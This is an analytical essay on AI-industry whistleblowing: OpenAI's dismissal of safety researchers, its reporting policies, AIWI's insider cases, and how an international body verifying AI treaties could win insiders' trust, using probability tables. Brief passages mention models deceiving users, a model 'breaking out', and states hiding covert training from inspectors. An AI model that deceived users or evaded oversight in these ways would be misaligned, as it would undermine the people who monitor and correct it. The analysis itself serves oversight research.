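Dismissals can make other employees more afraid to speak even if they don't know whether the company or the dismissed staff are right. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three dismissed researchers wrote that the company's communications about their dismissals were making staff "afraid to speak". Wang added that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next without being told why. The researchers have an interest in presenting their dismissal as a threat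 to everyone, and no independent count of frightened employees supports their claim. But the lack of a specific public explanation makes it somewhat more plausible. Suppose an engineer wants to tell METR about a gap in monitoring. By OpenAI's account, she is safe if she follows the rules on sensitive information. But since she doesn't know what the three did, she can't easily tell how close she would come to doing the same.

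The dismissals are much weaker evidence that speaking up is futile. Talking to outside investigators had contributed to a detailed report on the breach, which METR published in late August. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting outside auditors' access. If that happened, the dismissals would also make reports to outsiders less effective, because METR would find it harder to check them.

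To an OpenAI employee, the emails make internal reporting look useless because they lower the probability, in the decision rule, that the recipient is willing to act. The dismissals raise the expected personal harm by making contact with outsiders look dangerous. A company that tried to restore confidence by promising no retaliation would address the fear of being punished, but not the doubt that anyone would act on a report.

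### What OpenAI promises people who report

OpenAI had a formal reporting policy throughout these events, and outside experts rated it fairly well. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish such a policy, after criticism of agreements that barred departing employees from disparaging the company. It expanded the policy from three pages to 13 in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the policy protects employees' right to raise issues, including about AI safety.

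AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes several changes that address unanswered reports. Reporters should get an acknowledgment within two business days and an update within 30 days. Safety concerns have their own review process, with subject experts, senior leaders and possibly a board committee. There is also an anonymous channel. AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of the 13 recommendations it had made about the earlier one, and called it the most comprehensive policy that any leading AI company had published. At the time, Anthropic had released a policy on breaches of its own safety commitments, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a policy.

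These promises concern what happens to the reporter and the report, but they give employees little idea how likely a report is to change anything. AIWI found no information in the policy about how to appeal a decision, how well the system performs, or whether the company regularly tells its board, staff or the public what becomes of reports. Without data on outcomes, employees have to rely on stories, and the best-known recent one is about two emails that led to nothing.

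OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers violations of laws on AI safety and intentional violations of the company's own safety policies. Executives who decide to test quickly may violate neither. Staff can also report other kinds of misconduct, or behavior they are unsure about, but someone who complains that the rules are too weak cannot cite a violation.

In September 2026 OpenAI added another process. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, meaning model behavior that its developers did not intend. With the framework, the company published six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. An employee who notices that a model is deceiving its users can now see that the company sometimes investigates such behavior and publishes the result, which should make her more confident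 that it is willing to act. However, the framework is voluntary and covers the conduct of models, whereas the two employees who wrote to executives were complaining about managers, and they did so before any model had broken out.

Comparing anonymous and named reports could help show whether employees stay silent because they are afraid or because they think reporting is useless. If they are mainly afraid, named reports should fall after the dismissals, while anonymous ones hold steady or rise. If they mainly think reporting is useless, both should fall. OpenAI presumably has these numbers. But both could also fall because there are fewer problems to report, and employees who know about the phone checks may not believe that anonymous reports are anonymous.

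### Insiders who saw something change

The best evidence that speaking up is not futile comes from AIWI, which collected the cases of six named insiders and reports that some kind of company-level change followed each one.

| Insider | Company | Concern | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Agreements that silenced departing staff | Public scrutiny and an influence on proposed and enacted laws |
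| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Harm from its products, which the company concealed | An influence on EU and UK online safety laws |
| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | The end of the project |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Vehicle safety | A recall of two million vehicles and federal investigations |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and sexualized images from an AI tool | New safety features, though the tool stayed on the market |
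| Timnit Gebru | Google | Suppressed research on AI risks | A unit for responsible AI |

Six out of six cannot be read as a success rate because of how the cases were selected. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22: these six, in which the insiders are named, and 16 in which they stayed anonymous. It worked from public sources such as news reports and congressional records, which give the most coverage to disclosures that had consequences. An engineer who complained without result and quietly changed jobs would probably not have been among the cases reviewed. Only Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, and several of the cases have little to do with the most advanced AI models.

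"Change" also doesn't necessarily mean that the problem an insider raised was fixed. Gebru objected when Google executives blocked her research paper, and creating a new unit does not reverse that decision. AIWI acknowledges that it does not know how directly Kokotajlo's disclosure influenced the laws that followed. For most of the other cases, it says only that the insider "contributed" to the result, which leaves open whether it would have happened anyway.

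Even so, the cases are reasonable evidence against the view that speaking up never achieves anything. They give little reason to trust internal channels, because all six insiders tried those first and then went outside. They also give employees plenty of reason to be afraid. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in company shares, or 85 percent of his family's net worth. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed. Reading these cases could raise an employee's estimate of both what a public disclosure might achieve and how much they could lose by it.

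In the 16 anonymous cases, insiders told journalists about their concerns between March 2025 and February 2026. Six of the cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, including one in which more than 30 current and former workers spoke up. The insiders seem to have stayed anonymous out of fear, and at least some seem to have gone to journalists because they hoped publicity would work. In one case, soon after the press published an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. Another case would discourage anonymous sources, because OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked news stories with internal messages and documents to work out which employees had had access to the information.

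### The letter that 1,100 employees signed

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. People rarely sign letters they consider completely pointless, so this is some evidence that AI staff have not given up on raising concerns.

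The open letter is weak evidence about whistleblowing, because the signatories disclosed no wrongdoing and ran little risk. Those at OpenAI had their employer's support. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a supportive statement from the company and lists its chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety among the signatories, so an engineer there who signed was hardly defying her bosses. Signing also takes so little effort that someone who expects nothing from the government may still do it to put her view on record.

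Company leaders went further in September. Jacob Coxon, a little-known engineer at Anthropic, resigned and posted his fears that AI could cause human extinction. Within days, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow down, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). The Hugging Face breach and the July letter had already put pressure on these executives, so the order of events does not prove that Coxon's post changed their position. Some employees may still conclude that one person speaking publicly can influence an industry.

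The government's response was less encouraging to the signatories. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", and at the end of September he signed an agreement on voluntary steps that largely lets the companies police themselves. The US government has the power to do much more, so an employee who had hoped it would act has reason to doubt that it is willing.

### Outside recipients

Some smaller authorities are eager to hear from insiders but have less power. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that before a New York City Council hearing on AI in October 2026, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited current and former AI company employees to come forward on the record or confidentially. A council can hold hearings and pass local laws, but it has little control over how a company in California tests its models. SpaceXAI responded to the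 council's subpoena, but Menin's office did not expect it to send anyone. The three insiders Chen names as witnesses had all left their companies. This is consistent with current employees being afraid, though former employees also have more freedom to speak.

Members of Congress can ask companies about insiders' statements to the press. Constantin reports that OpenAI's August 31 reply to a letter from Representative Greg Casar did not mention the two employees' warnings. Casar and his colleagues learned of the warnings from the New York Times. In October, he led a second letter asking why OpenAI had fired the three researchers and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Casar was willing to keep asking, but OpenAI's incomplete answer shows how much a lawmaker depends on the company, or on another insider, for the facts.

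In November 2025 the European Commission launched an online tool for insiders to report suspected breaches of the European Union's AI Act to the EU's AI Office. They can answer questions and receive updates while staying anonymous. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models. Employees therefore have less reason to doubt the Office's legal authority than Stepanov had to doubt the World Anti-Doping Agency's when he began writing to it.

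Employees would find it harder to judge whether the Office is likely to use its authority in response to a tip. It would help if the Office published figures on the reports it receives and the sanctions that follow, as UK Anti-Doping does. Employees would also have to work out whether the AI Act covers their concern, which may be difficult if it involves an unreleased model that the company is still testing.

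## What belief in a verification body would do to disclosure of covert AI work

A body that checked whether states kept an AI agreement would face a harder task than the EU's AI Office, since the accused might be a government that helps fund the body and votes on its inspections. Researchers have worked out in some detail how insiders could contact such a body safely, but have written much less about whether insiders would expect it to act.

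### Channels, asylum and rewards

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose asylum guarantees and reporting channels that work even under intense state surveillance. They think governments could set up a whistleblower program in less than a year, while many technical ways of monitoring AI chips still need years of research. Insiders can also reveal breaches of loosely worded safety commitments, which technical methods often can't detect.

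Baker and colleagues concentrate on the problem that an insider under surveillance may have no safe way to send a message. Encryption doesn't help someone whose computer the state has tampered with or whose desk is in view of a camera. They suggest that the inspected state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit wouldn't give a whistleblower away. Employees could also check what their employer had declared about their own work. An engineer who knows of no violation might still notice that the declared training run isn't the one she worked on.

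*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training above a set scale and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Article X protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations, along with their families. It cancels any secrecy contract that would stop them from reporting and requires member states to offer them asylum, travel documents and secure transit.

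*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. It puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects.

| Proposal | Channel | Asylum | Rewards | After a tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Withstands intense state surveillance | Yes | None listed | Enforcement is outside their scope |
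| Baker and colleagues | Regular visits to a building the inspectors secure | Possible | Possible, for confirmed reports | Further investigation |
| Scher and colleagues | Confidential, and anonymous if the insider wishes | Member states must offer it | Not in the treaty text | Inspection if a council agrees, then possible sanctions or force |
| Scher | Secure, with an anonymous option | Possible, including for families | Modeled on the US program that pays 10–30% of penalties | International search warrants and short-notice inspections |

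The American reward program pays whistleblowers out of the fines that companies owe. A government that breaks a treaty may pay no fine, so the money for rewards would have to come from elsewhere. Scher and colleagues note that states could add rewards to their draft, but some might see this as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

A reward that depends on confirmation also gives little incentive to an insider who expects nothing to happen. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the body will confirm her report, a reward worth 50 to her adds only 5 to the expected value of reporting. The draft agreement offers asylum to anyone who provides credible information in good faith, whatever the body does next. Asylum could therefore persuade someone who thinks the body is useless, provided she has another reason to report.

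These provisions make reporting possible, safer or more profitable. Scher and colleagues say theirs are meant to make it "safer and less costly" to report violations. None of the provisions directly gives an insider reason to expect the body to act, although writers on AI policy know that this expectation matters. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, begins its list of further influences on whistleblowing with confidence that the organization would address the wrong.

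### What an insider could expect after a tip

An engineer could work out from the draft agreement what might happen to her report. Suppose she works at a hidden data center in the United States or China and writes to the coalition's technical body, and another member state asks for a challenge inspection of the site. The coalition's executive council has to approve the inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Her own government can therefore block the inspection alone, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires three-quarters of its council to stop one. The coalition council's members also fund the technical body and can veto its decisions.

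She has good reason to doubt that the council would be willing to act, however much she admires the technical staff. A colleague at a hidden site in a third country has less reason for doubt because his government has no seat on the council, though a powerful ally might protect that government.

However, the engineer's report could reach more than the council, because the technical body must pass everything it receives to both the United States and China without filtering it. The draft also lets any member state take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks and military strikes, which the council reviews but doesn't have to approve first. A rival government could therefore act on the engineer's report after her own government had vetoed an inspection. Whether she believed anyone was willing to act would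 then depend mostly on what she thought of the rival.

Under the same rule, her report goes to the government she is accusing. The draft requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, so its staff would presumably remove her name. But if only a dozen people know where the site is, a report giving its location narrows the possible sources to those twelve. An athlete's email to the anti-doping agency reached officials of the system she was accusing. An engineer who knew of that case might want a clearer promise of protection.

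Governments seem to prefer an independent institution when they expect a dispute. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) analyzed 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. Institutional bodies accounted for 21 percent of the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. The paper concluded that institutional credibility matters in adversarial cases. However, the sample of 13 is small and reflects what governments agreed to rather than whom an engineer would trust.

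Whether the body can act depends partly on what the engineer wants to report. Once the council calls for an inspection, the accused state has 24 hours to open the site. It can't easily move thousands of chips in that time, especially as officials from another member state may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. A small team testing a forbidden training method has much less to hide and could delete its files well before inspectors arrived. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading AI models required less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025.

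The international search warrants in Scher's catalog are meant for cases like this. Researchers usually keep notes on their ideas and experiments, so a search of their files and computers might find evidence of the work. An international judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve the warrant. The possibility of such a search would give an insider on a small team more reason to think that inspectors could prove something, but only if the judge was willing to approve it.

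Inspectors also need technical skill. An engineer who has spent months making a forbidden training run look like routine work knows how good the disguise is, so she may be both the most useful witness and the one who most doubts the inspectors' skill.

Even skilled inspectors may lack part of the evidence. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the International Atomic Energy Agency has wide authority to interview people in the nuclear programs of states that have accepted its stricter rules. But national intelligence agencies share information with treaty bodies voluntarily and inconsistently. An insider may know what a building is for, while a foreign intelligence agency knows how much power it uses. Either fact alone may not be enough to justify an inspection.

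### Measured and inferred steps

The claim that belief in a verification body would expose more covert AI projects combines several steps, and the evidence for them varies.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| People report more when they see recipients act | Measured in experiments, mostly with low stakes |
| Employees who expect results report serious wrongdoing more often | Partly measured, mainly as correlations with intentions |
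| The same is true of insiders on a secret state project | Inferred |
| Independence, voting rules and inspection rights shape what insiders expect | Conjecture |
| A higher chance that each insider reports makes exposure more likely | Arithmetic, if insiders decide independently |

Applying workplace findings to secret state projects is a large extrapolation, because an engineer who reveals a state secret may go to prison, and no experiment has tested a risk nearly that severe.

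Researchers could study the conjecture about voting rules and inspection rights now by randomly giving AI engineers one of four descriptions of a verification body. The descriptions would vary whether the accused state has a veto and whether inspectors can enter undeclared sites. If willingness and ability multiply, as in the simple decision rule, removing the veto should raise the intention to report much more when inspectors can enter than when they can't. The survey would measure only intentions, but nobody has that information yet.

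### Two hundred insiders or twenty

As Melman argued about missile programs, one report may expose a whole project. If n people know about it and each has an independent chance p of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The values of p in this table are invented:

| People who know | Each person's chance of reporting | At least one report | At least two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
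| 200 | 0.5% | 63% | 26% |
| 200 | 2% | 98% | 91% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 6% |

A campaign that raised reporting from 0.5 to 2 percent would look like a failure in an ordinary workplace, since 98 percent of witnesses would still say nothing. On a secret project with 200 insiders, the same increase would make exposure almost certain. With 20 insiders, the project would still probably stay secret. The last column applies if the body won't act until somebody corroborates the first report. In that case, a project with 20 insiders is very unlikely to be exposed, even at the higher rate.

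Two hundred people is a realistic number for a large AI project today. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers publicly credited with work on several AI models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and guard data centers or supply the chips. But a state hiding such a project would tell as few people as possible, and many of its engineers might not know that their work broke an agreement.

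A state could also respond to a more trusted inspectorate by cutting the number of people who know about the covert work. If each insider's chance of reporting rises from 0.5 to 2 percent and the state reduces the group from 200 to 50, the chance of at least one report barely changes, from 63 to 64 percent. The agreement might still benefit, because a group of 50 would probably work more slowly.

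AI may remove that penalty. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A covert project might then need only a few trusted people. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this training, but whoever removed it would know about the violation and could report it.

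A ban would also change who works on such projects. People who respect the law or fear prison would tend to leave, and a government could vet those who stayed. The remaining insiders might be much less likely to report than AI engineers in general, so a survey of engineers before the ban would overestimate p.

### When insiders share the same opinion of the body

The formula assumes that insiders decide independently, but they read the same news, hear the same security briefings and talk to one another.

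If each of the 200 insiders in the earlier example has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 98 percent. The result is different if they all share one opinion of the verification body. If there is a 50 percent chance that they all trust it, in which case each has a 4 percent chance of reporting, and a 50 percent chance that they all think it useless and stay silent, each insider's overall chance of reporting is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one report is only 50 percent. Adding another thousand insiders would hardly change this, because they would stay silent whenever the others did.

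A shared opinion of the body makes less difference on a small project. With 20 insiders, it lowers the chance of a report from 33 to 28 percent. A shared loss of confidence therefore does the most harm to a body that relies on large projects having many insiders who could report them.

One visible failure could cause that loss. Suppose a newspaper reveals that inspectors received an accurate tip about a hidden data center and did nothing because a council member objected. If every insider's chance of reporting then falls from 2 to 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one report from 200 people drops from 98 to 33 percent. A failure in another country could have the same effect. A public success could make everyone more likely to report.

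A government could also encourage distrust of the inspectors. A security officer could tell new staff that the inspectors pass on every name they receive, and the staff would have no safe way to check. Regular visits to the inspectors would give staff some independent information, which is another advantage of Baker and colleagues' plan.

Complete agreement is unlikely, however. In the 1980 survey of US federal employees, witnesses who stayed silent were divided within every agency over whether anything would be done. Employees of a secret project might agree more than they did, because they would hear fewer outside views.

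A few dissenters could make a large difference. If 190 of the 200 insiders would never report, but the other ten each have a 5 percent chance of reporting as a matter of conscience, the chance of at least one report is still 40 percent. A government would therefore try hard to keep such people off the project.

Staff could lose confidence in the inspectors all together, which is also a reason to combine whistleblowing with technical checks. A monitoring device attached to an AI chip would keep working if that happened. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect that agreements focused on verifying personnel might give states much less certainty than hardware verification can, because oversight of people is harder to scale.

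### Why a stronger body may get fewer reports

If insiders care only about stopping a covert project, they should report more when they believe the verification body is willing and able to act. But they may also care about how the response would affect their country. Under the draft agreement, the response could include sanctions or an airstrike on a building where their friends work.

An engineer might value stopping the project at 100, expect to lose 15 by reporting it, and rate an attack on her country as a loss of 1,000. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out any satisfaction from doing her duty.

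| Verification body | Chance that a report stops the project | Chance that it leads to an attack | Value of reporting before personal cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 0% | 10 | Silence |
| Moderate | 50% | 2% | 30 | Report |
| Strong | 80% | 10% | −20 | Silence |

She doesn't write to the strong body because she is sure it would act. A survey that asked only whether inspectors would act on a report would count her as a likely whistleblower.

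Her decision depends on what she thinks would happen without her report. If she believes foreign intelligence is about to find the site anyway, the chance of an attack may already be 10 percent. Reporting to the strong body then adds no danger and is worth 80. She may also hope that an early warning would allow a quiet settlement. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, including her own family, may accept a considerable risk of war to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect some people on covert projects to have such worries.

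Under their draft, member states would usually try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force, except in emergencies. This might reassure an engineer who reports an undeclared stock of chips. It would be less reassuring to one who reports that her laboratory is close to superintelligence, which other governments would surely call an emergency. The technical body couldn't promise her restraint either, because a member state would decide whether to attack.

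No study has measured how often fear for their country keeps people from reporting to an international inspectorate. Such an effect would fit the economic models in which harsh penalties can discourage reports.

Aggressive methods could also damage researchers' trust in inspectors. Scher's catalog includes sting operations, in which inspectors pretend to recruit researchers for a covert project. Researchers might then report every suspicious offer in case it was a test, but some of the extra reports would be about the stings themselves.

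Some insiders would choose a different recipient, such as a rival government, which doesn't need a council's approval and may be eager to act. The draft agreement protects people who inform "the coalition or a Party", so an engineer could go straight to a foreign government without losing her protection. It doesn't mention journalists, and the whistleblower programs that Baker and colleagues describe are non-public. Someone who trusts only the press might therefore have to report without protection, as insiders who exposed secret weapons programs did.

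These alternatives make the number of reports to the body a poor measure of its effect. If 30 insiders a year tell newspapers about violations and ten tell the inspectors, greater trust in the inspectors might lead 15 of the 30 to go to them instead. The inspectors would then receive 25 reports a year, but total disclosure would stay at 40. The change could still be useful, since inspectors may be able to confirm what a newspaper can only allege, but it wouldn't mean that fewer people were keeping quiet.

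Others would report regardless of what they thought of the body, like the doubters among Beri and Baker's whistleblowers. A stronger body would get few extra reports from such people, but their reports would be more likely to stop covert work.

### How a new body could earn belief

A new inspectorate has no track record for insiders to judge. Beri and Baker recommend that a new AI whistleblower office signal its effectiveness by being well funded and well staffed, and by getting endorsements from government officials and industry leaders. They note that two American reward programs started slowly, possibly because too few people knew about them.

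Scher wants national leaders to declare that taking part in a covert project is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders, and to encourage whistleblowing. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A similar order could reassure an engineer who thinks her president doesn't know about the project, but if she thinks the president approved it, she will take the declaration for a lie.

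A government would send a more convincing signal by giving up some control. It could agree in advance that an inspection will go ahead unless most of the council objects, or commit several years of funding that it can't withdraw. Insiders would then have less need to guess whether the body was willing to act, because fewer people could stop it. The draft agreement already requires an accused state to acknowledge another member's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But these deadlines don't commit the council to doing anything with the explanation.

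Inspectors could demonstrate their ability before any real tip arrived. Member states might hide a few mock clusters of chips, give the inspectors the kind of partial information an insider would have, and publish how many clusters the inspectors found. Engineers at declared sites would also see how competent the inspectors were during routine inspections. Watching an inspector ask the right question about a training log is better evidence of competence than any endorsement, though engineers would also notice if the inspector missed something obvious. These are suggestions by analogy, and nobody has tested whether they would affect reporting.

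A new body's first real cases would affect insiders' confidence in it the most. Suppose an insider thinks the body is equally likely to be independent or under the control of the accused state. She expects an independent body to act visibly on 60 percent of good tips and a controlled one on 10 percent. If the body acts on the first good tip she hears about, she should become 86 percent confident that it is independent. If it doesn't, her confidence should fall to 31 percent. If she were already 95 percent confident that an older body was independent, the same failure would lower her confidence only to 89 percent.

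A new body therefore has reason to wait until it can handle reports before opening its channel. The European Commission's reporting tool for the AI Act had been open for months before August 2, 2026, when EU law began to protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. Some people who reported before then may have had to rely on anonymity. The tool lets insiders go directly to the EU's AI Office instead of their national authority, a feature that a treaty body could copy.

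### Successes that stay secret

An inspectorate can't always publicize its successes. Harack and colleagues point out that the openness needed to prove a state's compliance may also expose its military or commercial secrets. The draft agreement requires inspectors to protect sensitive information and to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. A government may also be more willing to shut down a hidden project if it can avoid public humiliation. The insider who reported the project would know that something had happened, but insiders on other projects might never hear of it.

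Failures are harder to hide, because a whistleblower whom the inspectors ignored may go to the press. A body might act on 15 of 20 accurate tips but be able to publish only two of those successes because of secrecy. If four of the five people it ignored talk to journalists, the public will see two successes in six cases, a rate of 33 percent, when the true rate is 75 percent.

Publishing statistics could correct some of this. *call on ai companies publish your whistleblowing policies* notes that many companies outside AI regularly publish figures on the outcomes of internal reports. A company with hundreds of reports a year can do this without identifying anyone. But if a treaty body announced that it had received three tips last year, one about a particular country, that country's security service would start looking for the source. The body could combine figures from several years and countries,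 but insiders would then learn less about how it treats governments like theirs.

A verification body with confidentiality rules can still publish some information. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has such rules and publishes regular, detailed reports on major developments in its field. A panel of auditors from rival states could also examine the secret cases and announce only how many tips the body had followed up properly. Insiders might find a count that rivals agreed on more persuasive than the body's own account.

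Inspectors could explain some results privately during the regular visits that Baker and colleagues propose, without giving the whistleblower a letter. But Baker and colleagues also suggest that inspectors and the inspected state agree on what inspectors may tell employees, to keep inspectors from pressing staff for trade secrets. A government with a hidden project would have good reason to exclude the results of past tips from what inspectors may share.
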